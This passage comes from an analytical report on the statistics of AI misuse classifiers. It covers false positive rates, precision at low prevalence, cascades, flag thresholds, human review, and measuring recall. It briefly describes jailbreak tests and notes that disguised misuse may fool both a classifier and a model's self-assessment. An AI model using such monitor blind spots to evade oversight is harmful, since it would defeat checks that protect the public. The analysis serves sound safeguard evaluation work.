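Differences between users matter even more. Suppose everyone sends the same amount of harmless traffic. For 99% of users, the FPR is 0.01% per exchange, because they rarely ask about anything sensitive. The other 1% work close to a forbidden subject and have an FPR of 4%, so the average is still 0.05%.

| Users | FPR per exchange | Interrupted sessions (100 exchanges) | Interrupted sessions (1,000 exchanges) |
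|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone alike | 0.05% | 4.9% | 39% |
| The 99% | 0.01% | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| The 1% | 4% | 98% | Nearly 100% |
| Both groups together | 0.05% | 2.0% | 10% |

With 100 exchanges per session, the classifier interrupts only about 2% of all sessions, less than half as many as when everyone is alike. But half of those interrupted sessions belong to 1% of users, and the classifier interrupts 98% of that group's sessions. The total falls because many false flags occur in the same sessions. Users in the small group get four per session on average, and only the first in each session adds to the number of interrupted sessions.

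A 400-fold difference between users may be too extreme. When Kramár and colleagues used the model Gemini 2.5 Flash as a classifier, it flagged 0.3% of ordinary coding prompts and 14.09% of harmless security questions, a rate 47 times as high. If the small group's FPR were 47 times everyone else's and the average stayed at 0.05%, the classifier would interrupt about 4% of all sessions and 80% of the small group's. The overall rate would then be close to the rate for identical users, so it would be even harder to tell from it that one group could barely use the service.

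Published averages can hide this concentration. Willison (2026) quotes the original version of Fable 5's system card, in which Anthropic estimated that its safeguard against frontier AI development would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations. If those organizations sent 0.1% of all traffic, the safeguard would affect 30% of what they sent. If they were unusually large and sent 1%, it would affect 3%. Anthropic meant to catch this traffic, but the arithmetic would be the same for false positives.

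Biometrics has a formula for such cases. Instead of using one FMR for everyone, NIST gives each pair of groups its own. FMR_ij is the chance that a person from group i falsely matches a given person from group j, and n_j is the number of people from group j in the gallery. As long as all these chances are very small, the FPIR for someone in group i is approximately:

FPIR_i = FMR_i1 × n_1 + FMR_i2 × n_2 + ...

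The gallery's makeup therefore matters as well as its size. If false matches mostly occur between people of the same age and sex, adding young men to the gallery mainly raises the risk for other young men.

For misuse screening, i can stand for a group of users and j for a kind of check. Suppose a cybersecurity classifier wrongly flags 0.01% of exchanges for both a virologist and an accountant. In a session of 10 exchanges, each has a 0.1% chance of a false flag. Adding a biology classifier that wrongly flags 1% of the virologist's exchanges and 0.01% of the accountant's raises that chance to about 10% for the virologist, who would find the service much worse, but only to 0.2% for the accountant, who would probably not notice.

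NIST then multiplies each group's FPIR by the number of searches for people in that group to get the number of false positives the group receives. This number can be high because the group's members resemble many people in the gallery or because the operator searches for them often. Similarly, an AI provider could find that programmers receive the most false flags only because they send the most requests.

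Providers can also deliberately make the FPR differ between accounts. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, the company is factoring "account trust signals" into its safeguards for newer Opus models. The same harmless request could then be flagged on one account but not on another, so a single FPR for the whole service would not describe either account.

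### Where the analogy fails

Some safeguards do search a gallery. Online services compare uploaded images with hashes of known child abuse images. A hash is a short code that software computes from a file, and a perceptual hash changes only slightly when someone resizes or crops the picture. The software declares a match when two codes differ in few enough bits, much as Daugman's software does with irises. An AI provider can also compare new requests with a stored library of known jailbreaks. The binomial model fits these systems well. If a list held a million hashes and the FMR were one in a trillion, one harmless upload in a million would match a hash on the list, and doubling the list would double that rate.

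Most misuse classifiers instead compare a request with a category they have learned from examples, and nobody can count the entries in such a category. The number of classifiers is therefore not equivalent to the number of people enrolled in a gallery. A provider could merge its biology and chemistry classifiers into one that flags exactly the same requests, which would reduce the number of classifiers without changing any user's risk. One broad category can also cause more mistakes than ten narrow ones. The formula shows how known error rates combine, but it doesn't give the error rate of a new category, which the provider has to measure.

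A misuse classifier's error rate is harder to measure than a biometric system's, because people can disagree about the right answer. Two photos either show the same person or they don't, and fingerprints can often settle the matter. Even physics solutions are harder to label. Yeadon and colleagues had physicists and a pair of debating language models label the same solutions independently, and the two sides agreed only 79.3% of the time on whether a solution contained an error. Whether a security question is harmless is also often a matter of judgment. To test whether Fable 5.1 blocked too much defensive coding, Anthropic used a language model to decide which sessions were purely defensive.

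Most traffic is not borderline, so labelers will usually agree on it. But at an FPR of 0.05%, only one in every 2,000 harmless exchanges is a false positive, and that one is likely to be debatable. Relabeling a handful of requests could double the measured rate or reduce it to zero. The right label can also depend on the rest of the session. Kramár and colleagues tested their probes on conversations that begin innocently and turn into attacks, and on others that look similar but stay harmless. A single exchange from the beginning of either kind may not show which kind it belongs to, whereas a single comparison of two faces has its own correct answer.

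Another difference is that the traffic keeps changing. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) shows how badly a threshold can transfer from one kind of traffic to another. The researchers scored the risk that builds up over a conversation. Their system flagged all 120 harmless conversations in a sample of publicly shared chats when its threshold was tuned on one dataset, and none of about 1,000 when its thresholds were tuned on a second dataset. Another system in the study flagged 11.6% of the harmless conversations when tuned on one version of that second dataset and 20% when tuned on the other version.

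Face recognition also performs worse on unfamiliar photos, but NIST can test every new algorithm on the same mugshots. AI providers have no equally stable test. People bring different work to a more capable model, and a probe that reads one model's activations generally needs retraining for the next. Classifiers also change between releases. In August 2026, an update to Fable 5's safeguards cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in Anthropic's testing. An error rate therefore describes one version of a classifier on traffic from one period, and may be out of date within months.

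### Does this add anything to base-rate reasoning?

One could object that this argument doesn't need biometrics. Dent and colleagues needed only an error rate and a number of documents to show that rare mistakes can ruin a large collection. Base rates already explain why a small FPR produces many false positives when nearly all traffic is harmless. The binomial formula is also ordinary probability, and it applies equally to faulty light bulbs and faces.

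The objection is right about the totals. Anyone who knows the FPR per session, the number of sessions and the prevalence of misuse can calculate the number of false positives without the concept of a gallery. But this calculation takes the FPR as given. A reader can't tell from a single figure of 0.05% whether it applies to a check, an exchange or a session, how it changes with length, or whether the same few people receive most of the flags. In the examples above, the share of sessions interrupted ranges from 1% to 39% for the same average rate per exchange.

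Biometrics has reported these quantities separately for decades. NIST states the FPIR together with the size of the gallery, reports missed matches at a fixed FPIR, and checks whether an algorithm's FPIR grows with gallery size as the binomial model predicts. This check matters because some algorithms don't follow the model, and neither did some of the probes in Kramár and colleagues' tests.

AI researchers have begun to recommend similar habits. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of agent safety, advises developers to report violations both per step and per run, because long-running agents can look safe on average but occasionally fail badly. It also suggests recording the number of steps before the first violation. The survey covers agents' own failures, but the same measures would suit false flags. A provider could report recall at a fixed FPR per session of 100 exchanges,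 then show how that FPR changes in sessions of 1,000.

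## Of the requests that are flagged, how many are misuse?

The answer is the classifier's precision, which depends on its FPR, its recall and the prevalence of misuse.

### Calculating precision

Suppose a provider screens one billion exchanges a day, and 1 in 100,000 is misuse. Its classifier has a recall of 95% and an FPR of 0.05% per exchange. Of the 10,000 exchanges that are misuse, the classifier flags 9,500. It also flags 0.05% of the other 999,990,000, which is about 500,000. The precision is 9,500 divided by 509,500, or 1.9%. In general:

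precision = (prevalence × recall) / (prevalence × recall + (1 − prevalence) × FPR)

The volume of traffic doesn't appear in this formula. With 10 million exchanges a day, the same classifier would produce 95 correct flags and about 5,000 false ones, and the precision would still be 1.9%. Prevalence makes an enormous difference, however. These are the results for one billion exchanges with the same recall and FPR:

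| Prevalence of misuse | Correct flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 950,000 | 499,500 | 66% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 9,500 | 500,000 | 1.9% |
| 1 in 10 million | 95 | 500,000 | 0.019% |

Even in the last row, a flag is strong evidence because it multiplies the odds of misuse by 1,900 (recall divided by FPR). But if the odds start at 1 to 10 million, the flag raises them to only about 1 to 5,300.

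When misuse is this rare, improving recall barely raises precision. In the middle row, perfect recall would raise precision from 1.9% to 2.0%, while halving the FPR would nearly double it. To make half of all flags correct, the provider would need an FPR of about 1 in 105,000, 50 times lower than 0.05%.

Precision can be much higher on a test set than in real use. If half of the examples in a test set are misuse, the same classifier has a precision above 99.9%. Ho, Khushu and Raza (2026) address the same problem in systems that interrupt suspected deepfake calls. In *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes*, they propose reporting precision for a stated base rate, meaning the share of real-world calls that are attacks.

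A provider may still accept low precision, as Anthropic did when it launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked.

### The base-rate fallacy in intrusion detection

Stefan Axelsson (1999) described the same problem in software that watches a computer network for break-ins, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. The base-rate fallacy is judging evidence without considering how rare the thing it points to is. Axelsson's example is a medical test that is 99% accurate for a disease that affects 1 person in 10,000. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill.

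He then imagined a small site with a few dozen computers that log a million audit records a day. He assumed two attempted intrusions a day, each leaving traces in about ten records, so 2 in 100,000 records belong to an intrusion. If the software had an FPR of 1 in 100,000, 66% of its alarms would be real if it caught every intrusion, and 58% with a more realistic recall of 70%. With an FPR of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% of its alarms would be real, even if it caught every intrusion. Axelsson concluded that the false alarm rate limits the usefulness of such a system more than the detection rate does.

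Axelsson grouped the records in his example into 100,000 events a day, so an FPR of 1 in 1,000 produces about 100 false alarms and at most two real ones. One person could check them all, but he expected that person to stop caring. In a longer version published in 2000, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, he cited research on operators in power stations, paper mills and similar plants. He took this research to suggest that most operators would have lost all faith in a device by the time half of its alarms were false. He argued by analogy here because nobody had yet run such experiments in computer security.

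It applies only partly to misuse classifiers. The staff who review a classifier's flags can grow tired of false alarms, but that fatigue doesn't affect automatic blocking.

Axelsson also expected the problem to get worse, because faster computers would produce more data while intrusions would probably not increase at the same rate. An AI provider's precision could fall in the same way if harmless traffic grows faster than misuse, because the prevalence of misuse would fall. Growth in total traffic alone doesn't reduce precision.

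### How common is serious misuse?

Prevalence is the least certain number in the calculation. Providers and journalists have mostly published counts of users, accounts or reports, which are hard to convert into a share of traffic.

The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* summarizes a Wall Street Journal investigation, which found that hundreds of users had asked ChatGPT how to make biological weapons and poisons since the summer of 2025. eWeek's *OpenAI Updates ChatGPT to Better Respond to Mental Health Crises* reports that ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users during that period. If "hundreds" means 500, about one user in 1.6 million asked.

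The share of messages is probably even lower. If each of those 500 people sent 100 such messages in a year, they would account for 50,000 of roughly a trillion messages, or about 1 in 20 million. The 100 is a guess, and OpenAI could only count the people it noticed, so the true figure could be many times higher. But some of the 500 may have been curious rather than dangerous.

Broader categories are much more common. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, list how often four kinds of sensitive content occur in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations:

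| Category | Prevalence in WildChat |
|---|---|
| Self-harm | 0.05% |
| Hate or toxicity | 0.14% |
| Violence or extremism | 0.79% |
| Sexual content | 5.9% |

Even the rarest of these is 50 times as common as the 1 in 100,000 assumed above. But these figures are weak evidence of how common serious misuse is, since a conversation about self-harm may be a request for help. People who agree to share their chats may also differ from other users.

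Enforcement figures have a different weakness. Anthropic (2026) sent 15,079 reports to NCMEC, the US clearinghouse for child exploitation cases, in the first half of 2026. About 84% came from matching uploads against hashes of known images. Anthropic doesn't publish the number of uploads with these figures, so they can't be used to calculate prevalence. Its 11.4 million account bans in the same period are even less informative, because they cover every kind of violation, including use from unsupported countries.

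OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* describes individual cases in detail and reports that attackers rarely use only one platform and may use different AI models at different stages. Any one provider may therefore see only part of an operation, and that part may look harmless.

If a deployed classifier's recall is known, its flag rate sets an upper limit on how common misuse is. Anthropic's newer system flagged 0.05% of all production queries. If its recall on real traffic was 95%, the weapons-related misuse it targets made up at most about 1 in 1,900 queries, and fewer if any flags were wrong. With a recall of 50%, the limit would be 1 in 1,000.

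### Estimating prevalence from flags

In principle, a provider that knows its classifier's error rates can work backward from the flag rate to the prevalence. *AuAu* (2026), a benchmark that tests language models for authoritarian leanings, uses a standard correction for this:

prevalence = (flag rate − FPR) / (recall − FPR)

The correction is useful when what is being counted is fairly common. *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability* (2026), a study of UK police incident logs, found that a language model flagged evidence of substance misuse in 12.8% of cases. After human review and a statistical adjustment, the estimate fell to 5.0%. That adjustment relied on a single reviewer, so the lower figure is uncertain too.

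The correction fails when misuse is very rare. In the example with one billion exchanges, the classifier flags 0.05095% of traffic. If the provider knows that the FPR is exactly 0.05%, the formula gives the right prevalence of 1 in 100,000. The estimate doubles if the provider believes the FPR is 0.049%, and falls below zero if it believes the FPR is 0.051%. An error of one-fiftieth in the FPR therefore makes the result useless, and few providers could measure an FPR that precisely when people disagree about borderline cases.

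OpenAI encountered a milder form of this problem with conversations about suicide, which are probably far more common than weapons work. It estimated that 0.15% of weekly ChatGPT users have such conversations, but its *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* warns that small differences in measurement can significantly change figures for conversations this rare.

The definition of misuse can matter more than any of these errors. Anthropic intends Fable 5's classifiers to block both ransomware, which it prohibits, and "high-risk dual use" work such as penetration testing, in which security professionals attack a system with its owner's permission. Suppose 1 in 100,000 exchanges is prohibited and 1 in 1,000 is high-risk dual use, with the same recall and FPR as before. Then about 66% of flags are correct under the policy, but only 0.65% involve prohibited activity.

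### Using a cascade

One way to raise precision is to use a cascade, in which a second classifier checks the exchanges that the first one flags. Anthropic described two versions of its cascade in January 2026. In the earlier version, the first classifier was about a third the size of the second. Anthropic set its threshold so that it flagged the vast majority of attacks from internal tests, which sent about 10% of traffic to the second stage. The smaller classifier still accounted for about 77% of the system's compute because it read all the traffic.

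In the later version, a linear probe replaced the small classifier and escalated about 5.5% of traffic to the second classifier. For those exchanges, the system combined the two scores, weighting the probe's at 0.55 and the second classifier's at 0.45. It flagged 0.05% of all traffic, so the second check cleared about 99% of the exchanges the probe had escalated.

A cascade reduces false positives only if its stages make different mistakes. Suppose the first stage flags 99% of misuse and 10% of harmless exchanges, while the second, used alone, would flag 95% and 0.1%. With one billion exchanges and a prevalence of 1 in 100,000, the results depend on how many of the harmless exchanges that fool the second stage also fool the first:

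| System | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Second stage alone | 1,000,000 | 0.94% |
| Cascade, 10% also fool the first stage (independent mistakes) | 100,000 | 8.6% |
| Cascade, 50% also fool the first stage | 500,000 | 1.8% |
| Cascade, all also fool the first stage | 1,000,000 | 0.93% |

In the last row, the second stage examines only a tenth of the traffic, which saves a lot of computation, but precision is slightly lower than before because the first stage misses some misuse.

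Anthropic's figures suggest that the two stages' mistakes overlap considerably. Its single exchange classifier refused 0.038% of production traffic, and the earlier cascade refused 0.036%. If most refusals were mistakes and the two stages had erred independently, the cascade should have cut the rate by about nine-tenths. The comparison is imperfect because the cascade's second stage was a newer model and some refusals may have been correct. The clear benefit was that the cascade, together with other optimizations, needed less than a fifth of the computation.

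The probe may overlap less with the other classifiers, because it reads the main model's internal activations while they read the text. On jailbreak attempts, Anthropic found that the probe's scores correlated less with a text classifier's scores than two text classifiers' scores did with each other. This is good evidence that the probe catches attacks that a text classifier misses, but weaker evidence about false positives, because those occur on harmless exchanges. The probe also flagged more harmless scientific requests than the text classifiers did.

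Some first stages detect a topic rather than misuse. In the cybersecurity safeguards for Fable 5.1, Anthropic uses a probe that escalates any traffic it identifies as related to cybersecurity. This protects accountants from false flags because their requests rarely reach the second stage. Nearly all of a network defender's requests do reach it, so the first stage hardly reduces false flags for defenders.

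### Waiting for several flags

A provider can also wait until an account has collected several flags before acting. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes a similar approach for network security, using "waiting-time policies" to decide when to respond to alarms. The paper points out that so few users are hackers that someone who sets off one alarm may still be more likely to be a normal user than a hacker. Responding to every alarm is therefore expensive, but ignoring them all makes the system useless.

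If false flags are rare and independent, the number that a user receives in a year follows a Poisson distribution. With an average of λ flags, the chance of exactly k is λ^k × e^(−λ) / k!. Adding up the chances for zero to four flags and subtracting the total from 1 gives the chance of five or more:

| Expected false flags per year | Harmless exchanges per year at an FPR of 0.05% | Chance of five or more |
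|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 | 0.4% |
| 3.65 | 7,300 | 30% |
| 10 | 20,000 | 97% |

A rule of five flags a year therefore protects occasional users well but gives heavy users almost no protection. It also fails to protect someone who sends only 2,000 exchanges but works close to a forbidden subject and has an FPR of 0.5%.

The rule can still improve precision a great deal. One billion exchanges a day would come from about 180 million people if each sent 2,000 a year. The rule would then catch about 670,000 harmless users. If 1 in 100,000 exchanges is misuse and each person responsible sends 20 such requests a year, the rule would catch nearly all of the roughly 180,000 people responsible. The precision per account would be about 21%, compared with 1.9% for a single flag. But if each of them sends only two such requests a year, the rule misses more than nine in ten. Waiting for more flags works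 best against persistent misuse, but a single answer might be enough to do serious harm.

A shorter period would do much less to solve the problem of heavy users than the Poisson formula predicts. If the rule required five flags in the same calendar week, the formula predicts that it would catch fewer than one harmless user a year out of the 180 million. But the formula assumes that false flags arrive at random, and a student who spends one week on an essay about nerve agents could easily collect five in an afternoon.

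OpenAI considers accumulated flags before it cuts off developers who build products on its models. OpenAI's *Safety checks* explains that an organization whose requests to GPT-5 repeatedly reach high risk thresholds gets an error and a warning by email. If the requests continue past a deadline, usually seven days, OpenAI cuts off the organization's access to the model.

Counting flags by organization is also a problem because all of a company's customers add to the same total. A company with 10,000 customers who each cause one false flag a year would collect about 190 a week without any misuse, so a fixed limit would catch nearly every large company. OpenAI recommends that developers include a stable identifier for each end user in their requests, so that OpenAI can block one person instead of the whole organization.

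### Human review

People can also check the flags. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) says that when its systems flag an account or conversation, trained staff assess the surrounding conversation and any pattern of behavior over time. A classifier that scores a single exchange doesn't have this information.

The review workload depends on the number of flags, which grows with query volume. Reviewing 500,000 false flags a day at two minutes each would take about 16,700 hours, or about 2,100 reviewers working eight-hour days. Covering all seven days of the week with reviewers who each work five would take about 2,900 people. Two minutes is not much time to read a long conversation. At ten minutes per flag, the provider would need more than 10,000 reviewers on duty every day.

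Each of the 2,100 reviewers would see about 240 flags a day, of which four or five would be real misuse. Axelsson expected people to stop taking alarms seriously under these conditions.

Reviewers make mistakes too, and the base rate affects their results in the same way. If they correctly confirm 90% of the real misuse and wrongly confirm 1% of the harmless exchanges, they will confirm 8,550 cases correctly and 5,000 wrongly. Precision rises from 1.9% to 63%, but more than a third of the confirmed cases are still mistakes.

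Reviewing accounts takes much less time than reviewing every flag. The five-flag rule above would select about 850,000 accounts a year for review, including the 180,000 real cases. About 100 reviewers could spend 20 minutes on each account. The rule saves less time if false flags cluster on people in a few professions, because more harmless accounts then reach five flags.

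## What error rates have deployed classifiers shown, and how well are they measured?

The review workloads above depend on an FPR of 0.05% and a recall of 95%. Anthropic measured a similar FPR on live traffic, but the recall was an assumption, and recall is much harder to check.

### Published rates

Anthropic has published figures for its classifiers since February 2025. Two of the figures in the table below come from secondary sources. SC Media reported how Fable 5 handled offensive cyber tasks, and Willison quoted the estimate for frontier AI development. The last row comes from *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026), in which Claude judged its own conversations for signs of misuse.

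| Date | System | Unit | Design | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feb 2025 | First Constitutional Classifiers | Conversation | Random sample of 5,000 from live traffic, compared with an unguarded model | Refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points |
| Feb 2025 | First Constitutional Classifiers | Jailbreak prompt | 10,000 synthetic prompts | 4.4% succeeded, against 86% without classifiers |
| Jan 2026 | Anthropic's later implementation of the first design | Query | Live traffic | 0.073% refused |
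| Jan 2026 | Newer system, on Sonnet 4.5 | Query | A month of live traffic, scored without blocking | 0.05% flagged |
| June 2026 | Fable 5, launch safeguards | Session | Average given at launch | Under 5% triggered them |
| June 2026 | Fable 5, frontier AI development | Share of traffic | Anthropic's estimate | About 0.03% affected |
| June 2026 | Fable 5, cybersecurity | Offensive task | Tests with no attempt to evade the safeguards | 100% blocked |
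| Sept 2026 | Fable 5.1, cybersecurity | Harmful example | Recall test, all harm categories combined | Test saturated |
| Sept 2026 | Fable 5.1, cybersecurity | Session | Traffic to older models that a language model judged purely defensive | Far fewer blocks than Fable 5, more than Opus 5 |
| Oct 2026 | Self-assessment, on Fable 5 | Conversation | Comparison with a stronger classifier | 78% of that classifier's flags matched, at an FPR of 1% |

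All of these figures describe Anthropic's systems, so they can't be used to compare its classifiers with OpenAI's or Google's. Google DeepMind's tests of probes for Gemini, discussed earlier, used chosen datasets instead of live traffic. The table also has no figure for the newest Claude model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced that model on November 9, with safeguards for cybersecurity and biology.

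The units and designs differ between rows, so the rows don't form a trend. The only figure for Fable 5's launch safeguards as a whole is the session rate in Anthropic's announcement. As The Hacker News (2026) pointed out, that rate is only an upper limit on the share of sessions with a false positive.

### The 0.38% figure

The 2025 result is reported to two decimal places, but it is less precise than that. An increase of 0.38 percentage points in 5,000 conversations is 19 extra refusals. If these were 19 directly counted errors, the 95% confidence interval would run from 0.23% to 0.59%.

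But the 19 extra refusals are the difference between two totals, with and without classifiers, and chance affects both. Anthropic reported that the increase was not statistically significant. If, for example, the model refused 1% of conversations without classifiers and 1.38% with them, and the two results came from separate samples, the confidence interval for the difference would run from slightly below zero to about 0.8 percentage points. The classifiers might have caused almost no extra refusals, or twice as many as reported.

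The 87% drop that Anthropic announced in January 2026 compares this figure with the newer system's 0.05%. In its paper on the newer system, Anthropic also reports that its own implementation of the earlier design refused 0.073% of live queries. The newer system's rate is about a third lower than that. This comparison is also imperfect, since the two systems guarded different models and may have seen different traffic, but it is the better guide because both figures are refusal rates on live queries.

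### How many errors does a test need?

The precision of a measured error rate depends mainly on how many errors the tester sees, which is why small rates need large samples.

A tester who sees no false flags in n independent harmless exchanges can be 95% confident that the false positive rate (FPR) is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It holds because, if the true FPR is p, the chance of seeing no false flags is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. At this confidence level, a tester needs at least 6,000 harmless exchanges to show that an FPR is below 0.05%, and 3 million to show that it is below one in a million.

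A classifier that Anthropic added to Fable 5 blocks one particular jailbreak technique in over 99% of cases, according to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026). The rule also applies to missed misuse, so a tester would need about 300 attempts without a single failure to support that figure.

George Doddington, a speech researcher who worked on speaker recognition evaluations, proposed a "rule of 30" for tests that produce errors. After at least 30 errors, a tester can be 90% confident that the true error rate is within 30% of the observed rate. This is because a count of rare, independent events with an average of 30 has a standard deviation of √30, or about 5.5. A 90% interval extends 1.645 standard deviations each way, which is about 9 errors, or 30% of 30.

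The table shows how slowly the uncertainty shrinks when the observed FPR is 0.05%:

| Harmless exchanges | False flags | 95% interval for the FPR |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 5 | 0.016% to 0.12% |
| 60,000 | 30 | 0.034% to 0.071% |
| 200,000 | 100 | 0.041% to 0.061% |
| 2 million | 1,000 | 0.047% to 0.053% |

Anthropic's tests with human attackers fall short of Doddington's rule, since they produced between one and 13 serious jailbreaks per system.

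Comparing two versions of a classifier takes even more data. If the versions have small error rates p₁ and p₂, the number of exchanges needed for each is approximately:

n = 7.85 × (p₁ + p₂) / (p₁ − p₂)²

The factor 7.85 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. Distinguishing a rate of 0.05% from one of 0.04% takes about 700,000 exchanges per version. Distinguishing 0.038% from 0.036%, the live refusal rates of Anthropic's single exchange classifier and its first cascade, takes about 14.5 million. Session rates are higher, so comparing them takes smaller samples. About 6,700 sessions per version are enough to distinguish 5% from 4%.

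A provider can reduce these numbers by running both versions on the same traffic in a shadow deployment, because then only the exchanges on which they disagree matter. If the new version removed a fifth of the old one's flags and added none, about 80,000 exchanges would usually be enough to show the improvement, since they would contain about eight flags that only the old version raised.

These calculations assume that errors are independent. If false flags tend to arrive in groups of five, 500 flags contain about as much information as 100 independent ones, so the tester needs roughly five times as many exchanges. Sampling one exchange from each of many accounts helps reduce this problem.

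Low error rates are easier to measure in biometrics because each sample can be compared with all the others. Daugman got 200 billion comparisons from 632,500 iris images this way. A misuse classifier scores each exchange once, so 632,500 harmless exchanges provide only 632,500 tests. Even if none were flagged, the tester could only conclude that the false positive rate is below about 1 in 210,000.

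For a large provider, though, identifying which exchanges are misuse is usually harder than collecting a large enough sample. A service that handles one billion exchanges a day collects 700,000 in about a minute.

### Checking the flags

Reviewers can estimate a classifier's false positive rate (FPR) from its flag rate by checking a random sample of flags. Suppose a classifier flags 0.05% of traffic, and reviewers find that 900 of 1,000 randomly chosen flags are harmless. The FPR is then about 0.045%, because 90% of the flags are mistakes and nearly all traffic is harmless. At two minutes per flag, the review takes about 33 hours. The sampling error is only about ±0.001 percentage points.

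Disagreement over borderline cases would add more uncertainty than that. Two review teams might count 900 and 700 harmless flags in the same sample, giving false positive rates of 0.045% and 0.035%. A provider could still publish both figures, along with the instructions it gave its reviewers.

### Why live traffic doesn't reveal recall

Calculating recall requires knowing how much misuse the classifier missed, and the missed cases are among the exchanges it did not flag. In the earlier example of one billion exchanges a day, 10,000 are misuse. A classifier with 95% recall misses 500 of them, or about one in every 2 million unflagged exchanges. To find 30 of them by random sampling, reviewers would have to read about 60 million exchanges, which would take 2 million hours at two minutes each.

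If reviewers read a smaller sample of 10,000 unflagged exchanges and find no misuse, the rule of three gives an upper bound on misuse of 0.03% of unflagged traffic. The classifier could then be missing up to 300,000 cases a day while catching 9,500, so on this evidence alone, its recall could be as low as 3%.

Reviewers are more likely to find misuse that the classifier missed if they look at exchanges that scored just below the threshold. But this method doesn't find misuse that the classifier scored as completely harmless, which is the score that successfully disguised misuse would get.

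A provider can also use a second detector to look for misuse that the first one missed, as Anthropic does with self-assessment. After each response, the system adds a short instruction for Claude to reflect on the safety of the conversation. Claude then states whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm, whether it refused, and how urgently a person should review the conversation, with a one-sentence explanation. This takes little extra compute because the system can reuse computations from when it first processed the conversation.

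Zhang and colleagues compared self-assessment with a stronger classifier. At an FPR of 1%, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that the stronger classifier considered potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. That FPR means 10,000 false flags per million harmless conversations, which is far too many for automatic blocking on a large service but makes more sense for ranking conversations for review.

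The 78% measures agreement with the stronger classifier, not recall. Suppose the stronger classifier catches 80% of all misuse and all its flags are correct. Self-assessment then catches at least 62% of misuse (78% of 80%). It may also catch some or all of the 20% that the stronger classifier missed, so its recall could be anywhere from 62% to 82%.

The study's most informative result is that, since June 2026, self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had not identified. This is direct evidence that those methods had missed something important in live traffic, though it doesn't show how much they missed.

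A method ecologists use to count animals can also estimate how many cases of misuse two classifiers both miss. Ecologists catch and mark some animals, release them, and see how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. Suppose one classifier finds 600 confirmed cases of misuse, another finds 500, and 400 cases appear on both lists. The first classifier found 400 of the second one's 500 cases, which suggests that it has a recall of 80% and that there are 750 cases in total, including 50 that both classifiers missed.

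This works only if the two detectors miss different cases. If a disguise fools both, those cases appear on neither list, and the estimated recall is too high. Two language models from the same company probably miss some of the same cases. A user who tricks the model into treating a request as harmless may also cause it to label the conversation harmless in its self-assessment. An estimate of 80% is therefore better read as an upper limit.

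### Tests that the developer writes and grades

Developers can't measure recall on live traffic, so they measure it on examples they know to be harmful. In 2025, Anthropic generated 10,000 jailbreak prompts, including many of the most effective known attacks and some designed to get past classifiers. With the classifiers in place, 4.4% succeeded. The sampling error is about 0.4 percentage points either way, but the figure applies only to Anthropic's prompts. Those prompts resemble the classifiers' synthetic training data, so the classifiers may do better on them than on what real attackers come up with.

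Tests also become too easy. Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1 reports that the classifiers "fully saturate" the recall test for harmful cyber activity. The developer then can't use the test to detect improvements or small declines. A classifier could flag all 300 examples in a test and still have a miss rate of 1%. Combining all the categories can also hide a weakness in one of them. If a test includes only 20 examples of one kind of attack, a classifier could flag them all and still have a miss rate of 14% for that kind.

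Measured error rates also depend on how the developer finds the test examples. To test how Fable 5.1 handles searches for software vulnerabilities, Anthropic sampled traffic that its monitoring probes had flagged and had a language model label it. Misuse that the probes missed can't appear in that sample, so the test can measure how often the classifiers block flagged traffic, but not how much misuse gets past both the probes and the classifiers.

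In its January 2026 paper, Anthropic tested classifiers on about 7,000 exchanges from human attackers whose work had never been in the training data. This avoided a common problem, in which a classifier scores well by recognizing the habits of attackers it was trained on. But when Anthropic combined pairs of classifiers, it chose the weights that gave the best results on the same test set, which makes those results slightly optimistic. The effect is probably small for the combination of the probe and the text classifier, since equal weights did almost as well. Anthropic also counted an attack as stopped if the classifier flagged it at any point in the response. It acknowledged that this might understate the attackers' success, presumably because the model could have produced something useful before the flag.

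Anthropic's test of defensive work used labels from a language model, which create further errors. Suppose a model labels 10,000 sessions as defensive, but 100 of them are attacks. If the classifier correctly blocks those 100 and wrongly blocks 50 of the other 9,900, its true false positive rate is about 0.5%, but counting all 150 blocks as mistakes would give 1.5%.

The grader can also make the classifier's false positive rate look lower than it is. If both models misclassify the same network defender's work as an attack, the grader leaves that session out of the defensive set, and the false positive isn't counted. Such shared errors seem especially likely when the same company builds both models and gives them the same policy.

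Anthropic has published some evidence on how often such a grader fails. During a public demonstration in February 2025, it used Claude to judge whether answers contained enough detail to be harmful. The grader refused to judge about 1% of submissions overall and 10% for one question. Anthropic estimated that a rerun with improvements would have changed the outcome for 0.26% of submissions. That rate is good enough for most purposes, but it is about five times the 0.05% flag rate that Anthropic later reported. A grader with that error rate could not reliably measure an FPR of 0.05% unless people checked the cases that mattered.

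### Thresholds set on public chats

Before deploying a classifier, its developer needs harmless traffic to set the threshold. Anthropic used WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. It set thresholds for its implementation of the earlier design and for the new exchange classifier so that each refused 0.1% of WildChat. On live traffic, the earlier design refused 0.073% and the exchange classifier refused 0.038%.

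Both live rates were below the target, so setting the threshold on WildChat was cautious in these cases. But the two systems' live rates differed by nearly a factor of two, even though their rates on the public data were the same. Differences in the live traffic may explain part of the gap. The rate on public chats did not closely predict the live rate, and it can't be used to rank classifiers this similar.

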